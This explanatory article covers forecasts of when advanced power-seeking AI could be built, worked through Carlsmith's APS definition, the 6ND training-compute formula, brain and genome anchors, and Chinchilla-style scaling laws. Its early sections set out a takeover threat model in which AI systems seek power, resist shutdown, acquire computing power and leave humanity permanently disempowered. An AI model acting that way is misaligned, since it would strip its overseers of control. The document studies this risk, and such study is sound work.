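# How much compute and how large a model advanced power-seeking AI would need, and when it could arrive

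## What is being forecast and how training compute is counted

Forecasters of advanced AI estimate when developers will be able to build systems that outperform the best humans at important kinds of work, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation well enough to see that gaining power could serve their goals. Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then ask when a developer could carry out that much. Others extend the trend in the abilities of existing systems. Competent people have reached dates decades apart because they disagree about facts and because they are often forecasting different things, so the definition of the target comes first.

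### The target

The AI being forecast is an "APS system", which has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. A group of smaller systems working together also counts if it can almost fully automate the tasks. Carlsmith set this bar low on purpose, and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

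The definition of an APS system is somewhat vague. Two forecasters who agree on every number can still name different years if one would count a system that is superhuman at hacking and little else, while the other requires one that can also run a research programme. An APS system is also different from "transformative AI", which is defined by having an effect on the world comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Carlsmith wanted to describe the cause of such an effect instead. Several well-known forecasts estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and readers often mistake them for forecasts of APS systems.

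A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model does not qualify just by writing a business plan on request, because writing a plan is different from using it to choose actions. A system can qualify even if its goals are short-term or it plans only when given a task. A system that can only answer questions may also qualify.

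A system has strategic awareness if the model of the world it uses for planning is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could predict as well as a human what would happen if, for example, it resisted shutdown or acquired more computing power, and would use that knowledge in planning. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

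The definition includes planning and awareness because of the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any objective. A system that chooses actions by their consequences, and whose model of the world covers the consequences of holding power, can discover this whatever its objective. Carlsmith gives a small-scale illustration from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. Although the rewards depended only on seeing or not being seen, the hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades, and then to take the ramps away before the seekers could use them.

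Whether the same thing happens in advanced systems is an empirical question, and Carlsmith lists ways it might not. Training could teach a system never to consider plans that involve grabbing power, or power might do little to advance its objectives. One objection is that humans plan strategically and mostly do not seem power-hungry. Carlsmith replies that for most people the returns on seeking power are too low to justify the effort, but that most would still walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

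A forecast of APS systems can leave that dispute open, because the definition requires only that the system could see reasons to seek power. Carlsmith's full argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy.
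4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with severe effects (Carlsmith suggests damage above a trillion dollars).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Estimates of compute and model size bear directly on premise 1 and little else. Carlsmith put about 65% on premise 1 coming true before 2070, but only about 5% on all the premises coming true, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. So a forecast of when somebody could build an APS system is not a forecast of when one would seek power, let alone succeed.

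### The vocabulary of training

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts, and the model's size, N, is how many it has. The model processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of one, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. One multiplication or addition is one FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP used in training, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Because the totals are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so "+6 OOMs" means a million times more.

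Training a language model usually starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. Reinforcement learning typically comes later. The model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

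Inference is the use of the trained model with its parameters held fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers now widely scale up the compute that models use during inference. This can improve a model's answers without increasing C, so a forecast stated only in training compute depends on an unstated assumption about how much compute the model will use at inference.

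### Why the formula is 6ND

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used an early version of this estimate to study how a model's prediction error falls with size, data and compute.

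A network layer that receives 1,000 numbers and produces 1,000 numbers has a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. When a token passes through the layer, each parameter multiplies one input, and the product is added to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the layer uses 2 million FLOP per token. The same reasoning holds for the other large layers, so a "forward pass" through the whole network uses about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters.

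The "backward pass" then calculates how to change the parameters. For each layer, it computes how the error would change if each parameter changed, which determines the adjustment. It also computes how the error would change if each incoming number changed, which is needed for the calculation in the layer before. Each result takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, as shown in detail in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, which brings training to 6N per token and 6ND for D tokens. The first layer is an exception, according to the research group Epoch AI's note on the backward-forward FLOP ratio. Its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass, because there is no earlier layer that needs the second result. This hardly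 changes the total in a network with many layers.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, calculates the compute used to train the model. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14×10^23 FLOP.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. The GPT-3 paper ignores it because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models the paper covers. That share grows with the length of the passage. For a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, How To Scale Your Model calculates that attention takes as much compute as everything else only once passages reach about 64,000 tokens. Training on very long documents or tasks can reach that length.

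Many models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, N counts only the parameters active on each token, which can be far fewer than the total. D counts a token every time the model processes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example of a model that processes 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

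Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token because the model must first generate the text it will learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three parts for one common method: a forward pass to generate the attempts, a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and an ordinary training step. Using the figures above, the total is 2N + 2N + 6N, or about 10N per generated token.

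The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to training compute, so the European Commission wrote guidelines on what counts toward the total. For the largest models, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that are discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The total excludes evaluations, failed experiments, and exploratory research that helps only through what the researchers learn from it. C in this sense is the compute used to produce one model, and a company needs a good deal more than that to find out how to produce it.

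The guidelines also let developers calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. Training one language model in the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, this gives about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. An input-based forecast needs 6ND to estimate how much compute the system would require and the hardware formula to estimate how much a developer could supply.

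### From a target to a year

An early statement of how to reason from a training process to an APS system came from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a post from March 2021, Kokotajlo asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. One reader could not see how an enormous game-playing or text-predicting system would end up transforming anything. Kokotajlo suggested working through four questions:

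- Which skills and properties would combine to make an APS system? Kokotajlo named agency, reasoning and situational awareness, with persuasion, deception and hacking as possible additions.
- Does the training process reward the growth of those skills, so that a network which develops them performs better in training?
- Is the model big enough that it could in principle develop them?
- Does the training go on long enough that it probably will in practice?

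N and D answer the questions about size and length of training, but not the question about reward. No amount of compute makes up for rewarding the wrong skills. A network with ample parameters and data could still never learn to plan if planning didn't improve its score. Every compute-based forecast assumes that developers will find a training process that rewards the right skills, and 6ND can't be used to judge whether they will.

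Kokotajlo's list also stops short of a date. A full estimate goes roughly in this order:

1. Fix the target, such as an APS system.
2. Choose N, a size at which a model could plausibly have the required abilities.
3. Set D, the amount of training data for a model of that size.
4. Adjust for long tasks. If a system has to practise projects that last weeks, each lesson may cost far more compute than predicting a token does.
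5. Turn the total into a probability distribution, since nobody knows these inputs precisely.
6. Work out how much compute one training run can deliver, given the chips available and how long a run can sensibly last.
7. Find the year when the deliverable amount reaches the required amount.
8. Check the result against the measured abilities of existing systems.

One set of round numbers shows how the steps connect. Suppose that an APS system needs N = 10^13 parameters, or ten trillion, all of them active on every token. Suppose also that it trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio from experiments on how best to divide a fixed compute budget between size and data. Then D = 2×10^14 tokens, and

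C ≈ 6 × 10^13 × 2×10^14 = 1.2×10^28 FLOP.

A total of 1.2×10^28 FLOP is about 38,000 times the compute for GPT-3, or 4.6 OOMs more. The model itself is less far off than that ratio suggests. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts xAI's Grok 5 at about 6 trillion total parameters, though this is an outside commentator's figure and the number active on each token may be much smaller. At the speed and utilisation in the Commission's example, a million H100 chips would need a little over nine months to perform 1.2×10^28 FLOP.

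The number of operations per token is the least uncertain part of this estimate. If all 2×10^14 tokens came from reinforcement learning at 10N operations each, C would rise only to 2×10^28, an increase of about a fifth of an OOM. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, which is a smaller error still. Errors in model size matter far more. With D fixed at 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N², so a tenfold error in N produces a hundredfold error in C.

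## Choosing a model size

Nobody knows how many parameters an APS system needs, so forecasters base their estimates on something they can count, such as the human brain, the human genome or existing models. These estimates run from under 10^9 to about 10^15 parameters. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a range of about six orders of magnitude in parameters becomes about twelve in compute.

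### Matching the brain

Brains can do the work in question, so a network with a brain's processing power might have the capacity to learn the same abilities. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about the brain's processing power. Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates of the FLOP needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do.

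A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, which pass signals to each other across 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses. Suppose each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. Carlsmith finds that range plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts less than 10% probability on needing more than 10^21. Other methods serve mainly as checks. One scales up from the retina and visual cortex, whose functions artificial systems can partly reproduce, and another uses the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

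The range is wide because neuroscientists do not know which details of the brain matter. Researchers have had a map of the worm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, they could not use these methods to produce a meaningful description of how it processes information. Some experts therefore start from a simple model of the neuron and want evidence that it needs more detail, while others start from the full biology and want evidence that they can leave some out.

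All of this concerns the compute required to run a brain-like system. That requirement is already low, since one H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's estimates also assume enough memory and the right software, which in machine learning comes from training a model.

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the running cost into a parameter count for transformative AI. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra assumed that the system would perform about as many FLOP as a brain in each "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. Cotra then assumed the same ratio of parameters to FLOP as in existing neural networks. With round numbers, the conversion for a language model goes like this:

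1. Start from 10^15 FLOP per second and multiply by ten, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives this tenfold margin in a summary of Cotra's report.
2. Three or four words is about five tokens, and a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter therefore accounts for about 10 FLOP per subjective second.
3. Divide 10^16 by 10 to get N = 10^15.

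Karnofsky's description of GPT-3 implies a similar model size. GPT-3 would have to grow 100 to 1,000 times to come within range of a human brain, reaching 2×10^13 to 2×10^14 parameters before the tenfold margin is applied. A model with the example's 10^13 parameters would use about 10^14 FLOP per second at human reading speed, which is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure but still within the plausible range.

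The conversion depends on a ratio that engineers can change, since a network that uses each parameter many times per token needs fewer parameters for the same compute per token. The brain figure is also uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four OOMs, so N spans four and C spans eight. Karnofsky allows that a smaller model might be big enough, but also that Cotra might have underestimated the brain's effective size or how well designed it is. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough, and the minimum may be far lower.

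A quicker comparison treats one parameter as one synapse, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 parameters. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse by a single weight, the strength of its effect on the receiving neuron, and a parameter does a similar job in an artificial network. But synaptic weights change over several timescales, and neurons also communicate through diffusing chemicals, electric fields and direct electrical contacts, so a synapse may correspond to several parameters. An APS system may also need fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, since much of the brain deals with senses and muscles that the system could do without. The blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* puts the number of synapses at a few hundred trillion and says AI models are getting close, but Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, a 2026 model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times fewer.

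### The genome as a bound

Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record, so the genome fits in about 750 million bytes. Its instructions for building a brain have to fit in that space, along with those for the rest of the body. One of Cotra's hypotheses sets N, the number of parameters, equal to this number of bytes. GPT-3 had more than 200 times as many parameters.

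A genome describes a brain before it has learned anything. A trained model's parameters must also store the facts and skills that a person learns during life, so the size of the genome is not an upper limit on N.

Cotra's version avoids this problem by changing the rest of the calculation. The system has few parameters but performs as many FLOP per subjective second as a brain. That is more than a million per parameter, compared with about 10 in an ordinary language model, so the formula 6ND would badly understate its compute. Training would also resemble evolution, with each data point covering years of experience. Cotra's median compute for this hypothesis is therefore higher than for a brain-sized network that learns from short tasks, despite the much smaller N. Epoch AI notes that Cotra also adjusted the estimate upward, partly because existing networks look little like a genome.

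The genome is more informative about what researchers still have to discover. Whatever inborn design makes human learning work so well can be described in less than a gigabyte. This limits how complicated the missing ideas can be, but not how long it takes to find them.

### Birds, brains and planes

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the differences between brains and artificial networks, and our ignorance of how brains work, are almost no evidence that transformative AI is hard to build. Critics of brain-based forecasts often point out that brains seem to learn by different rules and from less data, and that nobody understands how they do it. Kokotajlo replies that human brains would look exactly as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for transformative AI.

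Engineers can often just build something bigger, whereas natural selection favored intricate, compact designs whether or not simpler ones would work. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a longer childhood would mean more exposure to predators and accidents. Selection was also already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever special-purpose parts could evolve with little additional search.

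Kokotajlo's precedent is powered flight. The aeroplane arrived at about the time that engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, even though in the late 1800s nobody understood how birds soar without flapping or how they avoid crashing. Kokotajlo guessed that this ratio was the key variable before having the data, then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to chart historical engines, and the chart fitted the guess. On this account, the Wright brothers' insight and experiments determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. For AI, Kokotajlo takes the key variables to be the network's size and its training time. Enlarging a failed design doesn't make it work, but larger networks and longer training make a working design easier to find.

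Flight is a single case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. Engineers could also weigh an engine and measure its power, whereas the size of a brain in parameters is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The argument doesn't determine N, because it is equally compatible with a network ten times larger than a brain and one a hundred times smaller. But it is a reason not to raise N merely because brains have some feature that AI lacks.

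An objection of this kind has to name a property that advanced AI needs, and show that developers won't learn how to achieve it soon after reaching brain-like scale. Kokotajlo's best candidate, adapted from Cotra, is data efficiency. The most consequential jobs, such as running a company, leading an army or designing new chips, offer few chances to practise. A slow learner would make serious mistakes, and the world would change before it became competent. Larger networks learn from less data, but networks a few OOMs larger might still need more data than humans do, and researchers have tried to close the gap for decades. Kokotajlo considers this a good argument but doesn't accept it, and suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed to be as energy-efficient as birds.

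Evidence since then weakens the first half of the objection for some kinds of work. A person who read nonstop from birth to age 32 would read about 5 billion tokens. MAI-Base-2 trained on 50 trillion, ten thousand times as many. Models still need far more text than a person to learn, but they have become good at mathematics and programming, which have plentiful text and many answers that a program can check. The objection is still strong for running a company, which has much less of both.

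### Starting from existing models

Forecasters can also start from an existing model and estimate how much larger it would have to be. Because most of the largest models are mixtures of experts, they then have to decide whether to measure size by total parameters or by the parameters active for each token.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the design with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Each layer of Mixtral has eight parallel blocks, called experts, where an ordinary network has one large block. A small network called a router picks two of the eight for each token. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. The hardware has to keep all 47 billion in memory, and the model can store knowledge in all of them, but the compute per token depends on the 13 billion.

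This is why N in C ≈ 6ND counts only active parameters. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, give MAI-Base-2's size as 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 80 billion active. With 50 trillion tokens, its training took

6 × 8×10^10 × 5×10^13 = 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

Using the total instead would give 8.4×10^26, which is 35 times too high.

Two other 2026 models show how far the counts can differ. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one from the American company Arcee, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a smaller one from Yandex. The last column is 6ND, calculated using the active parameters.

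| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1×10^23 |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 3.2×10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3×10^24 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 50 trillion | 2.4×10^25 |

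MAI-Base-2 has fewer than half as many active parameters as GPT-3, but its training took about 76 times the compute. Nearly all of the extra compute went into training on more data. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also reached about a trillion total parameters. The newsletter article *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table* notes that every open-frontier model it compares is a mixture of experts.

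Most size figures for closed models, such as Nesov's for Grok 5, are outsiders' estimates. Models can be compared indirectly by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). According to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, Microsoft's new base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Microsoft's result suggests that a few trillion total parameters are enough for text prediction near the 2026 frontier, but it doesn't reveal GPT-5.6 Sol's size, because better data or methods can make up for fewer parameters. For instance, Yandex's model beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base on two tests of factual knowledge with less than a third of the total parameters and less than a quarter of the active ones.

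That result also shows a problem with starting from existing models. Multiplying a current model's N by some factor assumes that current models fall short because they are too small. If they instead lack practice at long projects, for example, a model a hundred times larger could have the same weakness.

### Expert work from small models

Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion total parameters and 35 billion active ones, scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics exam for high-school students. It also solved 52.8% of the demanding software-engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Carlsmith's (2020) examples of what a human brain can do include solving a complex software problem within an hour and earning a perfect score in a mathematics competition. MAI-Thinking-1 now does work of that general kind with 0.1% to 1% as many total parameters as a brain has synapses.

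The model would also need little compute to run. Each token takes about 7×10^10 FLOP, so at 100 tokens per second it would use 7×10^12 FLOP per second, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range.

So models can reach expert performance in mathematics and programming with fewer than the 10^14 parameters that would match the brain's size. It is less clear how far this applies to an APS system. These models were trained on far more text than any person could read, and they can write long chains of reasoning before answering, so data and inference compute may be compensating for their smaller size. That could fail on tasks with little data. However, an APS system does not need to do everything a brain does. It seems reasonable to give real weight to the possibility that current models are already large enough and that the remaining problem is training.

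### What the choice does to the example

The table applies C ≈ 120N² to three values of N, again with every parameter active and a million H100 chips at 50% utilisation.

| N | D (tokens) | C (FLOP) | Multiple of MAI-Base-2's compute | Time on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2×10^13 | 1.2×10^26 | 5 | about 3 days |
| 10^13 | 2×10^14 | 1.2×10^28 | 500 | about 9 months |
| 10^14 | 2×10^15 | 1.2×10^30 | 50,000 | about 77 years |

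A large developer could train a model with 10^12 parameters many times a year. It could not train one with 10^14, the low end of the synapse count, without far more or far better chips. The example's 10^13 is between the two and is 125 times the number of active parameters in MAI-Base-2.

If 10^13 were instead the total parameter count of a mixture of experts with MAI-Base-2's proportions, only about 290 billion parameters would be active. Training on the same 2×10^14 tokens would then take 3.4×10^26 FLOP, about 14 times MAI-Base-2's compute instead of 500 times. But it is unclear whether the number of tokens should stay the same. MAI-Base-2 trained on 625 tokens per active parameter and only about 18 per total parameter, so a rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives very different amounts of data depending on whether it counts active or total parameters.

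## Setting the amount of training data

Developers could train a model with 10^13 parameters on any amount of text, and the compute required would rise in proportion to that amount. Forecasters usually choose the amount with a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. The example's 20 tokens per parameter comes from a law published in 2022, which replaced a very different rule. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

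### How error depends on size and data

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 means a typical probability of about 14%. Developers often publish loss as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss.

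Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
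- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, with B and β in the same roles.

Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from experiments. With α = 0.35, making a model ten times larger reduces the loss from its limited size to 45% of its previous value.

Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget C = 6ND. Making the model 1% larger then means using about 1% less data. The larger model lowers the size term by α% of its value, and the lost data raises the other term by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

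αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α equals β, both exponents are one half. With a hundred times more compute, the best model is then ten times larger and trained on ten times more data, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. If α is smaller than β, model size should grow faster than data. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, loss depends on compute alone: L = E + K/C^κ, where K is a constant and κ = αβ/(α+β).

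### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in 2020 with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They concluded that, as compute C grows, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. The large models of the next two years were accordingly trained on little data for their size. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens.

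Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time, then found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
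2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss was high for models that were too small and for models so large that the budget bought them little data, so the best size was in between.
3. They fitted the formula for L(N, D) to all the runs.

The best N grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, the team used roughly as much compute as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against Gopher's 60%.

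Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter runs from measurements partway through longer ones, before the rate had fallen. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues later gave a different explanation. They reproduced the 2020 rule, then arrived at Chinchilla's by counting the compute in the model's last layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training and tuning the training settings to each model size. They found that lowering the learning rate carefully was not essential. Their corrections matter most for small models, which made up most of the 2020 study.

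The Chinchilla paper had an error of its own. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from one of its charts and repeated the third method. The published constants fitted those points poorly, and implied a best ratio several times higher than the 20 tokens per parameter used for Chinchilla. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and it agrees with the other two methods. Applying it to both models shows what was wrong with Gopher:

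| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 |

By this formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio could match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

### What the rule does to a forecast

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes C ≈ 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so a forecaster can calculate the model size from a compute budget as N = √(C/120). For example, 10^29 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 2.9×10^13 parameters on 5.8×10^14 tokens. For a model with ten trillion parameters, the formula gives 1.2×10^28 FLOP and 200 trillion tokens, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' projection of 1.3×10^28 FLOP and 216 trillion tokens.

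The ratio of 20 is approximate. Because α is slightly smaller than β in the corrected fit, the best ratio falls slowly with scale and is about 14 at the example's budget. From experiments for Llama 3, a 2024 model, Meta estimated that the best ratio was higher, at 41 tokens per parameter (402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens). With N fixed, going from 14 to 41 triples C, an increase of half an OOM, which is small compared with the uncertainty in N.

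The switch from Kaplan's 2020 rule to Chinchilla's 2022 rule made a much larger difference to anyone who had already fixed the model size, N. If GPT-3 is enlarged to 10^13 parameters, Kaplan's rule increases its training data only about 4.5-fold, to 1.3 trillion tokens, and training takes 8×10^25 FLOP. Under Chinchilla's rule, training a model of that size takes 150 times as much compute. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which based model size on the brain, was less affected because it assumed that data grows as about the 0.8 power of N. Raising that power to 1 adds a fifth of an order of magnitude to the compute estimate for every order of magnitude by which the forecast extrapolates model size.

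A forecaster who had instead fixed a target loss should have moved the date closer, because the better split needs less compute to reach any given loss. So the same discovery could make an APS system look further away or nearer, depending on whether the forecaster thought it needed a certain number of parameters or a certain loss. The second assumption seems more natural for a language model, because Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

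### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards. The corrected fit shows what it costs to keep the loss the same with a smaller model:

| Model size (best split = 1) | Tokens | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1/3 |
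| 1/4 | 18 | 4.5 | 1/4 |

Halving the model's size from the optimum takes only 26% more training compute to reach the same loss. In the example, the smaller model would save enough compute in use to offset this after processing about 3×10^14 tokens. Google reported in October 2025 that its products processed more than four times that many tokens every month. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for small models, since the model generates so much text during training. By this formula, however, a model seven times smaller than the optimum could never reach the same loss, no matter how much data it was trained on.

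Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. According to The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*, Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active parameter.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters is harder to interpret for mixtures of experts, or sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. MAI-Base-2 looks extremely overtrained if the ratio counts only these active parameters, but almost exactly Chinchilla-optimal if it counts them all. Neither comparison is quite right, because the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter came from models that use every parameter on every token. Researchers have fitted separate scaling laws for sparse models, but *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which draws on more than 280 training runs, covers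 models of up to 5 billion parameters, and MAI-Base-2 is 560 times that size.

Developers also train on the same text more than once, so D can exceed the amount of distinct text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that repeated text was almost as useful as new text for up to about four passes. Its value then fell, and by around 40 passes further repetition had almost no benefit.

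### How well the 2026 fit predicted a large run

Before training MAI-Base-2, which repeats some of its data, Microsoft trained a series of smaller models with the same design and matched the amount of repetition. Bu and colleagues, at Meta, give the formula that Microsoft fitted:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177)

The 0.696 is the floor E, and the other term is the loss that more compute can remove. Ten times more compute removes about a third of that loss, and about 50 times more removes half. At MAI-Base-2's 2.4×10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 0.804.

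Bu and colleagues wanted to forecast loss throughout training, including the final loss. They found that when models train with the same number of tokens per parameter and suitably adjusted settings, their loss curves have nearly the same shape after rescaling. They estimated this shape from Microsoft's smaller models, which had 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, and the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 saved checkpoints. Their forecasts extrapolated about 130-fold in compute and were within 0.34% of the loss at later checkpoints on average and within 0.3% of the final loss.

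An error of 0.3% in the loss corresponds to about 13% in compute, which is tiny by the standards of these forecasts. However, the test was easier than a true prediction because Bu and colleagues made the forecast after the run had finished, used its early checkpoints, and took the final loss from Microsoft's formula. If Microsoft had included MAI-Base-2's own result when fitting that formula, the match at the end would be weak evidence that the method can predict. Their forecast for a model with 7 billion parameters is a stronger test, since it relied only on runs of models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion and stayed within 0.5% throughout. OpenAI had also forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after that run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

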